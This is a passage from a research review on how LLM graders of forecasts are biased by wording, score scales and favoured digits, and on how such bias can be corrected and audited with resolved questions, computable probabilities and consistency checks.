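Size alone may not explain why these questions are hard. The benchmark states the silver shortage in millions of ounces, so the answer counts as 117.6, but the same question would belong in the top group if the shortage were stated in ounces. Grouping questions by outcome also exaggerates the effect somewhat. A question lands in the top group partly because its outcome was higher than expected, and even a calibrated forecaster's intervals would miss more than 10% of such outcomes. This probably accounts for only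 a small part of the drop, since each group covers a wide range.

Intervals that are too narrow are a sign of overconfidence, while Alur and colleagues found that models hedge on yes/no questions. Both results can be right, because a model whose 90% interval ends at 200 implies a roughly 5% chance of a higher outcome, but might well give 15% when asked for that probability directly. A grader could therefore judge the same belief differently depending on whether the forecast is an interval or a probability.

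### Cyberattacks, ransoms and rising seas

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared models with experts on both kinds of number. They treat the yearly damage from a type of attack as a product:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For one ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems of increasing ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI system became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this may simply be because a probability can't exceed 1.

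They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same estimates, in the roles of five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These errors compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 30% too low, their product would be 66% too low, and if each were 70% too low, it would be 97% too low. In the full calculation, the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's, and Murray and colleagues warn that the model's figures may systematically understate total risk.

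The experts could also be wrong. Only nine of the 43 people invited took part. A few very high estimates also pulled the average of the experts' combined risk distribution above its 75th percentile. The gap between the model and a typical expert was therefore smaller than the gap between the averages.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of model estimates. Fritz also co-wrote the cyber-risk study. The Delphi method combines the judgements of experts, who give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts and the mediator with language models.

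To test the estimates against known answers, the researchers hid an AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it, in a single round, from the results of other agents. For the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The calibration error was lower, at 1.6 to 4.1 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel within each group of predictions.

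These are good results, but the task was fairly easy. The panel knew the names of the agents and how similar agents had performed, and success rates are usually much higher than the tiny probabilities in forecasts of catastrophe. One of the larger errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel knew about, which is the usual situation in forecasts of AI progress. The ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible were also too narrow, as in QuantSightBench. These ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading them as calibrated intervals.

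Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with their panels. The models' probabilities were again close to the experts'. Opus 4.1 estimated larger increases in the number of attackers and the number of attempts than the experts did when the assumed AI system was very capable, while GPT-5.1's estimates stayed closer to the experts'. Language models therefore don't always underestimate quantities.

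Both models estimated much lower ransoms than the experts did. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The estimates were low because most of the simulated experts, in their written reasoning, multiplied these figures and started from $165,000. That is the average over all victims, but the question was about the amount paid by those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the experts' median.

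The mistaken starting point is exactly 70% below the right one, which matches the largest gap that Murray and colleagues report for quantities. The same misreading may have caused that gap, although neither paper establishes this. A grader that misread the question this way would judge the experts' figure to be more than three times too high, even if it had no general bias against large numbers.

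The time horizon also had an effect. In a repeat of a study on melting ice sheets, the models estimated that sea level would rise about 65 mm by 2050 under strong warming, compared with the human experts' estimate of 120 mm. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The outcome is not yet known, and a grader that used one model's estimate as its standard would favour very different forecasts from a grader that used the other's.

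### Do grave events seem more likely?

People sometimes judge an event to be more likely because its consequences would be more severe. In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed people a clear picture of an event's objective probability and varied only how bad the event would be. Participants judged a controllable event to be more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were closer to neutral.

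Harris and colleagues explain this by the costs of error. Underestimating the risk of a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose someone thinks that the true chance could be anything from 0% to 10%, with every value equally plausible. The Brier score rewards the average, 5%. If each point of underestimation costs k times as much as a point of overestimation, the best answer is the value r for which

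P(true chance is below r) = k / (k + 1)

With k at 4, this gives 8%. Stating 8% may be a sensible way to prepare for the worst, but it is a biased forecast. A grader that had learned this habit from human writing would reward caution about catastrophes over accuracy.

In language models, researchers have mostly studied whether an event is desirable, not how grave it is. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop starting to sell online. They asked separately for the probability of success and of failure, which should add up to 100%. Their measure of bias is

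bias = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

A positive result is called optimism and a negative one pessimism. Fourteen models had positive averages, from 4.2 to 16.6 points. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative averages, at −5.1 and −7.7 points.

But these labels are misleading. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the sum unchanged, so the measure can't show whether a model leans towards good outcomes or bad ones. The table gives average answers from a smaller set of runs.

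| Model | Success | Failure | Bias* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | Optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | Optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | Optimistic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | Pessimistic |

*Some figures differ from the sum by 0.1 because of rounding.

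Three of the five "optimistic" models gave failure a higher average probability than success. Cho and Koshiyama say GPT-5.4-mini inflates both probabilities and is not really optimistic. Since the scenarios have no known outcomes, we can't tell which models overestimate the probability of success.

The test does show that most of these models give too high a probability to whichever outcome the question names, while a few give one that is too low. This could affect a grader that relies on its own estimate. For example, a 45% forecast of failure is equivalent to a 55% forecast of success, but compared with GPT-5.4-mini's averages, the first is 10.8 points too low and the second only 2.3. Yeung's participants also rated equivalent forecasts differently depending on which outcome the forecast named, though the participants already knew the result.

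The direction of the error seems to depend on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Cho and Koshiyama compared early versions of open models with the finished chat versions. The sum of the two probabilities was lower in the chat version for all five Qwen pairs and higher for all four Llama pairs. When a scenario stated the base rate, all the models repeated it and the error disappeared. The error may therefore matter most for forecasts without a base rate, which include most forecasts of AI catastrophe.

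The error also changes with the task. In a pilot with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. For six of the models, the two ratings totaled 13 to 70 points less than 100. For every model, the ratings for the significance of the opportunities and of the risks totaled more than 100. Grading a forecast is another task, so a model's error when producing probabilities may not predict its error when grading.

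Another of their tests is closer to what graders do. They strengthened the evidence for or against an outcome in steps and checked whether the model's probability moved the right way. It moved the wrong way in about 27% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and language, and in 28% to 33% in English. Random movement would be wrong about 50% of the time if ties were rare. Murray and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less. A model that often updates in the wrong direction may be a poor judge of whether a forecaster updates in proportion to new evidence, which is one of the criteria in Chai and colleagues' rubric.

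OptimismBench includes no catastrophes. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) come closer to testing whether an event's gravity matters. They gave nine models samples of probabilities and asked them to choose a description for each sample, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The samples were presented as being about floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or trips to see the northern lights. Changing only this context could change how well the models' descriptions matched the numbers. Giving the models a summary of each sample made them less sensitive to context, but their descriptions remained miscalibrated.

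This doesn't show that models describe grave risks in stronger terms. The calibration score counts how often a model uses a stronger word for a lower probability than for a higher one, so a model that consistently exaggerated the risk of floods could still score well. The lowest central probability was 5%, far above the probability of many catastrophic risks.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite Jackson and colleagues (2025), who found that models were less likely to put a probability into words when the scenario was more severe. If graders behave the same way, forecasts about the worst outcomes will be the most likely to go ungraded.

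## Which features of the wording and of the score scale change a grade?

The wording of a forecast's rationale and the grader's score scale can both change the grade even when the quality of the forecast stays the same. A rationale can be brief or long, calm or alarmed, and may or may not cite sources. The scale might be 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. The evidence below is indirect because it comes from graders of other texts, such as chatbot answers, exam solutions and summaries.

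### Assertive, detailed and longer answers

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, which tests graders for 12 biases. It starts from pairs of chatbot answers that people have ranked. For each wording cue, a language model rewrote both answers, adding the cue to the worse one and removing it from the better one. A stronger model then checked the pairs, and the team kept only those in which the better answer was still better. To test whether a claim about majority opinion affects graders, the team left the answers unchanged and added a sentence saying that most people prefer the worse one.

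The table shows how often each cue turned a correct choice into a wrong one. Auto-J is an older open model fine-tuned for judging. The Skywork reward model scores each answer separately, so the majority test does not apply to it.

| Cue | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11% | 23% | 31% | 16% | 74% |
| Assertive tone | 6% | 12% | 10% | 6% | 46% |
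| Concrete detail | 2% | 10% | 6% | 8% | 75% |
| Citations | 3% | 11% | 6% | 4% | 42% |
| Emotional tone | 6% | 7% | 8% | 5% | 33% |
| Claimed majority | 20% | 15% | 9% | – | 32% |

Assertive wording had a much smaller effect on the Skywork model than hedging had on the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. Tone was the main difference between two one-line exam answers, but it is probably a small part of the difference between two long chatbot answers. A forecast's rationale is usually closer in length to a chatbot answer.

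Adding concrete detail to a forecast scenario, such as exact figures or technical terms, can't make it more likely. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid in Texas in March can't be more likely than an AI-assisted attack on any power grid at any time. A grader that rewards detail could therefore give the better grade to the less likely scenario.

The percentages overstate how strongly the cues attract the best judges. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct choices to wrong ones but also 291 wrong choices to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Some of these changes are probably noise. For Auto-J, the figures were 1,149 and 201, and its accuracy fell by 21 points.

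Some of the switches from the worse answer to the better one may also have happened because judges penalised the cue. JudgeBiasBench puts wording cues only on the worse answer, so a judge that penalises a cue looks more accurate. Researchers also have to put the cue on the better answer to detect a penalty.

### Newer judges penalise padding, citations and emotion

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, including Jev, and seven LLM judges. The graders chose between two answers, one known to be better, with instructions to ignore the answers' length and order.

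The table shows by how many percentage points each cue changed the share of choices that went to the answer with the cue. The first two columns of figures are medians. The LLM judges of 2026 include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Cue | Typed decision models | LLM judges of 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | +15 | +7 | +17 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0 | −1 | +13 |
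| Padding on the better answer | −4 | −12 | +9 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | −14 | −22 | +12 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | −26 | −36 | +6 |
| Emotional tone on the worse answer | −1 | −1 | +5 |
| Emotional tone on the better answer | −58 | −68 | −16 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured long answers, as language-model judges are reputed to do. Human raters in the forecasting tournament similarly favoured long rationales. Newer language-model judges, however, penalised padding. The padding only repeated what the answer already said, so these results don't show how the judges treat a rationale that is long because it contains more facts. JudgeBiasBench found that some strong judges from 2025 still favoured longer answers, but its rewriting also shortened the better answer, which could have removed useful content.

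Citations also lowered grades, contrary to the usual claim that judges favor them. For the median typed decision model, adding a citation to an answer reduced that answer's probability by 0.12 if it was the worse answer and 0.17 if it was the better one. A citation on the worse answer raised the median model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while one on the better answer lowered it to 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low figure for citations in JudgeBiasBench could therefore equally mean that it penalizes citations or that it ignores them.

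This distrust may have been justified, because a language model had invented the citations, including a remark about a bird leaving its nest that it attributed to Nelson Mandela. Forecasters are supposed to cite sources, and Chai and colleagues' rubric gives marks for authoritative ones. A judge that penalised real citations would work against that rubric, but Lukassen and colleagues tested only invented ones.

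An emotional tone had the largest effect. It lowered the probability that the median typed decision model assigned to an answer by 0.27. When the better answer was the emotional one, that model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The tone made little difference on worse answers because the graders already rejected almost all of them. On better answers, a fearful tone lowered the probability by 0.58 and a cheerful one by 0.29.

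Forecasts of catastrophe are more likely than most to sound fearful, so this bias could lower their grades. But the effect may differ in size for forecasts. In this test, both answers were correct and differed mainly in clarity, and GPT-4-Turbo's emotional rewrites may have made the better one less clear. One angry rewrite begins with a question about whether the answer really has to be spelled out. Some of the lost marks were probably deserved, and nobody has had people judge the same rewrites to find out how many.

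A claimed majority was the only cue in the table that raised grades for the newer judges. For the median typed decision model, it increased the probability of the favoured answer by 0.10. The increase was 0.06 when the claimed majority was 60% and 0.13 when it was 90%. Beyond the changes expected by chance, the claim altered 6% of choices by the LLM judge Qwen3.8-27B, but 26% and 27% of choices by two typed decision models built on it.

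A crowd's opinion is often good evidence in forecasting. If 500 forecasters have a median of 30%, a grader has reason to doubt a forecast of 90%. In these tests, graders read only an unsourced sentence that most people preferred one answer, which deserved much less weight. The results suggest that a line such as "most readers found this forecast convincing" could sway some graders, but they can't show whether graders give a real crowd forecast too much weight.

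Graders mostly reversed choices they had been unsure about. In most of the tests, the typed decision models reversed 30% of the choices they had made with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were an emotional tone and a citation on the better answer, which often reversed even confident choices. Choosing between two competent forecasts of when AGI will arrive would often be difficult, so irrelevant wording may matter more there than it does for exam answers.

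A cue can also move a grade without changing which answer the grader chooses. With tone, citations and claimed majorities, the median model kept the same choice but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 in about a fifth of cases. Such a shift would not affect a ranking, but it would affect a model trained on the probabilities as rewards.

### How an opinion becomes a digit

An LLM judge writes its grade as text. Before it writes a digit, the model computes a number called a logit for every possible next piece of text. If l(k) is the logit for grade k, the probability of that grade among the permitted ones is

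P(k) = e^l(k) / Σ e^l(j)

where the sum covers all permitted grades j. The software then picks the most likely digit or draws one at random according to these probabilities.

Some digits start with an advantage. One simple way to describe this is to split the logit into two parts:

l(k) = opinion(k) + habit(k)

The opinion depends on the text being graded, and the habit is the model's general tendency to write a given digit. A habit of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles a digit's weight relative to the others, regardless of the forecast's quality. Such habits probably come from training text, where some numbers appear far more often than others.

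Unusual score ranges can reveal a grader's habit of favoring certain numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on different ranges and converted every grade to a scale from 0 to 100. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0, which converts to 80, in 58.5% of cases. On a range from 0 to 5, it gave 5, which converts to 100, in 78.9% of cases. The model seems to have used 7 as a convenient number for "very good" without adjusting to the maximum of 7.2.

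In the main comparison of thirteen ranges, 14.2% of grades differed by more than 10 points from the grade on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Rounding can't easily explain these differences, because whole marks on a 0–5 scale are 20 points apart, so rounding to the nearest mark moves a grade by at most 10 points. The figures include ordinary variation between runs, so the range itself accounts for somewhat less.

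Across eight benchmarks, 19.9% of grades moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgement, such as writing and following instructions, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and coding. Grading the rationale of an unresolved forecast also calls for judgement. Stronger judges were usually more stable, but larger models were not always more stable than smaller ones.

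Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer makes grades from different ranges easier to compare. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of maths grades that differed from the 0–5 grade by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended questions in the Arena-Hard benchmark, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The instruction doesn't necessarily make grades more accurate, and it may be less useful for forecasts, since a judge without access to the outcome has no clear standard for an excellent forecast.

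### Reversing or relabelling the scale

Much the same team reversed the score scale in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent", kept the descriptions of quality the same, and converted each reversed grade s back with 6 − s. If a judge followed the descriptions, its converted grade would match its original grade, apart from noise. The team also ran the original scale twice to measure that noise.

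Reversing the score scale made judges less consistent in 34 of 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and reduced agreement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of them. Gemma-4-31B gave the same grades on 97.7% of summaries when it repeated the original scale, but on only 80.8% when the scale was reversed, a drop of about 17 points. GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement with the reversed scale, 81.9%, but dropped only 4 points because it was less consistent when repeating the original scale.

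A reversed scale is harder to follow, so some of this loss may come from confusion that wouldn't arise on an ordinary scale. But forecasting does use reversed scales, as when a judge asked to predict a Brier score has to give a good forecast a low number. Asking the judge for a grade on which higher is better, then converting it, would avoid the problem.

The team proposes averaging the original grade with the converted grade from the reversed scale. If a judge wrote 4 for every forecast regardless of the scale's direction, the converted grade would be 2 and the average would be 3. The preference for 4 would cancel out, though the average would contain no information about the forecast. The team reports that averaging does not reduce agreement with human judgements.

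Smaller changes to the rubric also change grades. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compared five judges' grades on a plain 1–5 rubric with their grades after one change to the prompt. For GPT-4o, listing the marks from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 24% of grades, depending on the benchmark. Replacing the numbers with letters changed 18% to 20%, and using Roman numerals changed 16% to 23%. These figures include noise. In the reversed-scale study, the smaller GPT-4o-mini changed about 6% of its grades on one of the same benchmarks when the prompt stayed the same.

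Adding a reference answer labelled as worth 5 points had the largest effect, changing about 46% of GPT-4o's grades. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a good example shows the judge what the top mark means, and Li, Dou and colleagues cite earlier work in which reference answers made judges more accurate. In forecasting, a reference answer would be riskier because it would contain a probability. A judge shown a reference forecast of 20% might grade other forecasts by how close they were to 20%, just as a judge with its own estimate favours forecasts near that estimate. The study did not include forecasts, so this is untested.

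Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so all three allowed equally fine grading. Averaged over all the items, the models' scores agreed most closely with the students' on the 0–5 scale and least closely on the 0–10 scale.

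The study is a weak reason to prefer a 0–5 scale for forecasts. It used only 25 items from each of six benchmarks, and the best scale varied among them. It also measured agreement with people, which is a poor guide to whether a grader can recognise an accurate forecast. It is safer to conclude that grades from different scales aren't interchangeable, even after conversion to a common range, so anyone comparing forecasts should grade them all with exactly the same prompt.

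### Taking the mean of the possible grades

When a judge writes only its most likely digit, it discards most of the information in its probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, test an alternative that uses all of them. The software reads the probability of each permitted grade, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%, multiplies each grade by its probability and adds the results:

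mean grade = Σ k × P(k)

The probabilities below are invented. They show a judge's opinion of two forecasts on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely grade | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0% | 5% | 15% | 45% | 35% | 4 | 4.10 |
| Forecast B | 0% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 5% | 4 | 3.35 |

For forecast A, the mean is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.10. The usual method gives both forecasts a 4, but the mean reflects the judge's lean towards 5 for A and towards 3 or lower for B.

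Wang and colleagues checked how often each method picked the answer that people had labelled as better. The mean grade did better than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When models scored answers from the RewardBench collection one at a time, without explaining the grade first, using the mean raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time.

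Forecasts of similar quality would probably produce many ties as well, so this benefit could carry over. But the mean can only recover distinctions the judge has already made. If the judge can't distinguish a good forecast from a slightly better one, small differences between means may reflect wording or chance.

When a judge explains its reasoning first, its grade usually concentrates on one digit, so taking the mean of the possible grades adds little. For GPT-4o, writing an explanation first reduced the typical spread of the grade from about 10% of the scale to 4%. When judges scored answers and the software took the mean, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. But a judge may need to work through the argument to check whether the evidence supports a stated probability. One compromise is to have the judge write several separate assessments and average their grades,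 which takes more computation.

### Correcting for favourite digits

The mean still includes the judge's bias towards particular numbers. If a model tends to write 4, the extra weight on 4 pulls every mean towards it. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) estimates this bias by asking the model for random numbers, since an unbiased model would make every number equally likely.

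They use ten differently worded requests for a random whole number within the scoring range and average the probabilities that the model gives to each number. Call this average H(k), for habit. With n permitted grades, an unbiased model would give each a probability of 1/n. The correction for grade k is

B(k) = ln(1/n) − ln H(k)

which is negative for numbers that the model favours and positive for those it avoids. When the model grades a text, the software adds λ × B(k) to each logit, recomputes the probabilities and takes the mean. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction.

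Suppose the judge in the example, when asked for a random number from 1 to 5, gives 4 a probability of 40% and each of the other numbers 15%. With λ at 1, the correction multiplies the weight of 4 by 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 and the other weights by 0.20/0.15 = 1.33. After rescaling, forecast A's mean rises from 4.10 to 4.14 and forecast B's falls from 3.35 to 3.10. The gap between them grows from 0.75 to 1.04, because the judge's habit of choosing 4 had hidden part of the difference in its opinion of the two forecasts.

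The digit a model tends to produce may depend on the task, so a second version puts the grading instructions before the request for a random number. The table gives the average rank correlation between the grades of five small open models and human scores. The last column shows results for an older method, which measures the model's bias toward certain digits by having it grade an empty input, such as "N/A".

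| Texts | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers with task instructions | Empty input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Summaries | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The largest average gain was on sentence similarity, and most of it came from Llama. With task instructions, Llama's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. The correction helped little on chatbot answers, which are probably the closest of these texts to a forecast's rationale. A model may favor different numbers when it picks one at random than when it judges an argument.

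The digits in a forecast could also bias its grade. A forecast of 70% contains a 7, which might make the judge more likely to give a grade of 7. Neither random numbers nor an empty input would reveal this preference, and these studies don't test for it. Researchers could do so by changing the stated probability and checking whether the grade tends to match its digits.

Neither taking the mean nor correcting for favourite digits would remove the effects of wording. If a fearful tone lowers a forecast's grade, the grade will stay lower under both methods. The random-number method also needs texts with known scores, because Asato and colleagues choose λ by comparing the corrected grades with human ones. For forecasts, resolved questions would be a better standard than human grades.

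## How is a grader's bias measured?

To measure a grader's bias, an auditor needs a standard for the grade each forecast deserves. That standard can come from problems with a computable probability, questions that have resolved, or human experts. A few checks don't require a standard because they test only whether a grader's answers contradict one another. Nobody appears to have published a full audit of a forecast grader. The studies below tested either graders of other kinds of text or models that state probabilities, and the audit design after them adapts their methods to forecasts.

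### Problems with a computable probability

Suppose a system must pass two independent tests and has a 90% chance of passing each. The chance that it passes both is 81%, so an auditor can calculate the expected Brier score of any forecast without waiting for an outcome. Forecasts of 71% and 91% are equally good, since each is 10 points off and costs 0.01. (Under the log score, 71% is the better of the two.)

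Pairs like this allow a simple measure of bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives LLM judges pairs of answers for which the right verdict is a tie, and calculates

b = P(judge prefers the target) − P(judge prefers the other answer)

The target might be the longer answer or, in this example, the 91% forecast. A grader that chose 91% in 65% of trials, chose 71% in 25% and declared a tie in the rest would have a b of 0.65 − 0.25 = +0.40. A grader that followed the Brier score would have a b near zero.

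*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested typed decision models on questions whose correct answers can be computed. Software generated items such as customer-support tickets, and a rule in the question determined each ticket's correct priority. One version left out the customer's tier, so two priority levels fitted equally well and the correct probability of each was 50%. Jev still put 89% on its top level on average, while three open models put between 28% and 51% on theirs.

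New items of this kind cannot have appeared in a model's training data, and their labels are exact, but the texts are artificial. A small classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained on other items from the same software answered every test question correctly. Real forecasts also rarely come with stated odds. The models in OptimismBench no longer gave contradictory answers once a scenario included the base rate, so a grader might look unbiased on the two-test problem and still be biased on forecasts about AGI.

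### How many resolved questions does an audit need?

For events without known odds, the best standard is the outcome, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast. The Explanation Quality Markers study used this standard when it compared GPT-4o's marks with forecasters' accuracy. The grader must not already know the outcome, so an audit can only use questions that resolved after the grader's training data ended, and these are mostly short-range.

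The other drawback is luck. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. The difference between their Brier scores is

(0.7 − o)² − (0.6 − o)²

which is −0.07 if the event happens and +0.13 if it doesn't. The average is 0.6 × (−0.07) + 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.098. After n independent questions the standard error is 0.098/√n, so the expected difference reaches two standard errors when n is 384. For a true chance q and an error of d, the general formula is

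n = 16q(1 − q)/d²

Detecting an error of 5 points instead of 10 would therefore take 1,536 questions instead of 384. Both figures are too low for reliable detection. If the true error is 10 points, the difference observed with 384 questions would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting that error takes about 750 questions.

The calculation assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each pair of forecasting models using only the questions that both answered. With separate sets of questions, each forecaster would need to answer about 1,920, even if all the questions were equally hard.

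Questions about AI are also rarely independent, since one new model can settle several benchmark questions at once. If the questions came in groups of ten and the score differences within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the required sample would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 1,075 questions.

The formula fails for rare events. By its estimate, about 200 questions are needed to tell a forecast of 1% from a true chance of 0.1%. But in 82% of samples of that size, no event would happen, and a forecast of 0% would then look best.

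Calibration has a similar problem, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show some error by chance. If the forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, the share that happen will typically differ from 70% by 3.7 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues therefore divide each model's calibration error by the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show on a sample of the same size.

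Finding out which of two probabilities a grader scores higher takes far less data than finding out whether the higher score is deserved, which requires resolved questions. Suppose a grader's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, and it gives a forecast of 70% half a point more than a forecast of 60% on every question. Then 32 pairs of grades are enough for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero.

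### Comparing a grader with experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared model graders with experts on four kinds of text, none of them forecasts: school essays, chatbots' replies to harmful requests, answers to specialist biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The study tried five ways of prompting five models, all now surpassed by newer ones. The table gives the average distance from the experts' grade as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

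| Grader | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the original rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with a rubric refined by a model | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| Prometheus, an older model trained for grading | 28.6% | 34.6% | – | – |
| Non-expert people | 15.9% | – | 18.7% | – |

The original rubric, in a single prompt, usually worked best. When a model refined the rubric, GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests more than quadrupled, so an audit's result holds only for the exact prompt the auditor tested.

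The comparison with non-experts is weaker because it uses only three people for each type of text. On biology, GPT-4.1's error was 5.3 points lower than theirs in a simple regression. When Dev and colleagues controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. The human baseline also fell from 18.7% to 13.7%, which suggests that the second regression compares the model with one of the three people instead of their average.

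Average distance also mixes bias with noise, because it doesn't distinguish grades that are too high from grades that are too low. An auditor should therefore report the signed error too, as Dev and colleagues do in an appendix.

The main advantage of expert labels is that experts can grade a forecast today even if it resolves in 2040. They can tell whether a rationale misstates a fact or ignores an obvious scenario. But their grades are opinions, and in the forecasting tournament people's ratings barely correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts. Dev and colleagues warn that some of the remaining error on their own benchmarks may come from wrong expert labels or ambiguous questions. Expert labels are therefore better suited to checking how a grader scores rationales than how it scores probabilities.

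### Checks that need no labels

A grader that gives a 70% chance that forecast A is better than forecast B, and a 60% chance that it is not, must be wrong somewhere. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for such contradictions in Jev and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. They took 160 texts, each of which had exactly one of three possible labels, and asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not. If s and n are the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions, probability theory requires

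s + n = 1

A grader's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Jev's answers missed this total by 0.064 on average. Qwen's missed it by 0.293 when the probability was read from the model's first word, and by 0.122 when the model wrote the probability out. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen's first-word answers rejected both the statement and its negation.

Noise and differences in confidence could both distort this comparison. Noise alone produces some contradictions, but repeating Jev's questions showed that it would account for a gap of only 0.013. A model that answers near 0% or 100% also has less room to contradict itself. Among pairs in which both models gave the statement similar probabilities, the gaps were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen, so confidence doesn't explain the difference.

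The same questions can reveal the direction of a bias. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, so the probabilities from the three separate questions should add up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14, an average of 0.380 instead of one third. An auditor could likewise ask a grader, in separate questions, whether a forecast is poor, whether it is fair and whether it is good. The closest of these tests to grading is an audit of Jev on 48 judging examples, also cited by Li and colleagues, in which the gap between a question and its negation was 0.045.

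These checks can prove that a grader is wrong, but a grader that passes them all may still be wrong. For example, a grader would pass if it always gave the more confident forecast an 80% chance of being better and the other a 20% chance.

Agreement between graders is also an unreliable guide to bias. *VoirDire* (2026) presents a proof that scores alone cannot show whether graders agree about quality or share a bias toward a feature such as length. Distinguishing the two requires pairs of texts in which one feature has been deliberately changed.

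### Swapping the number and the rationale

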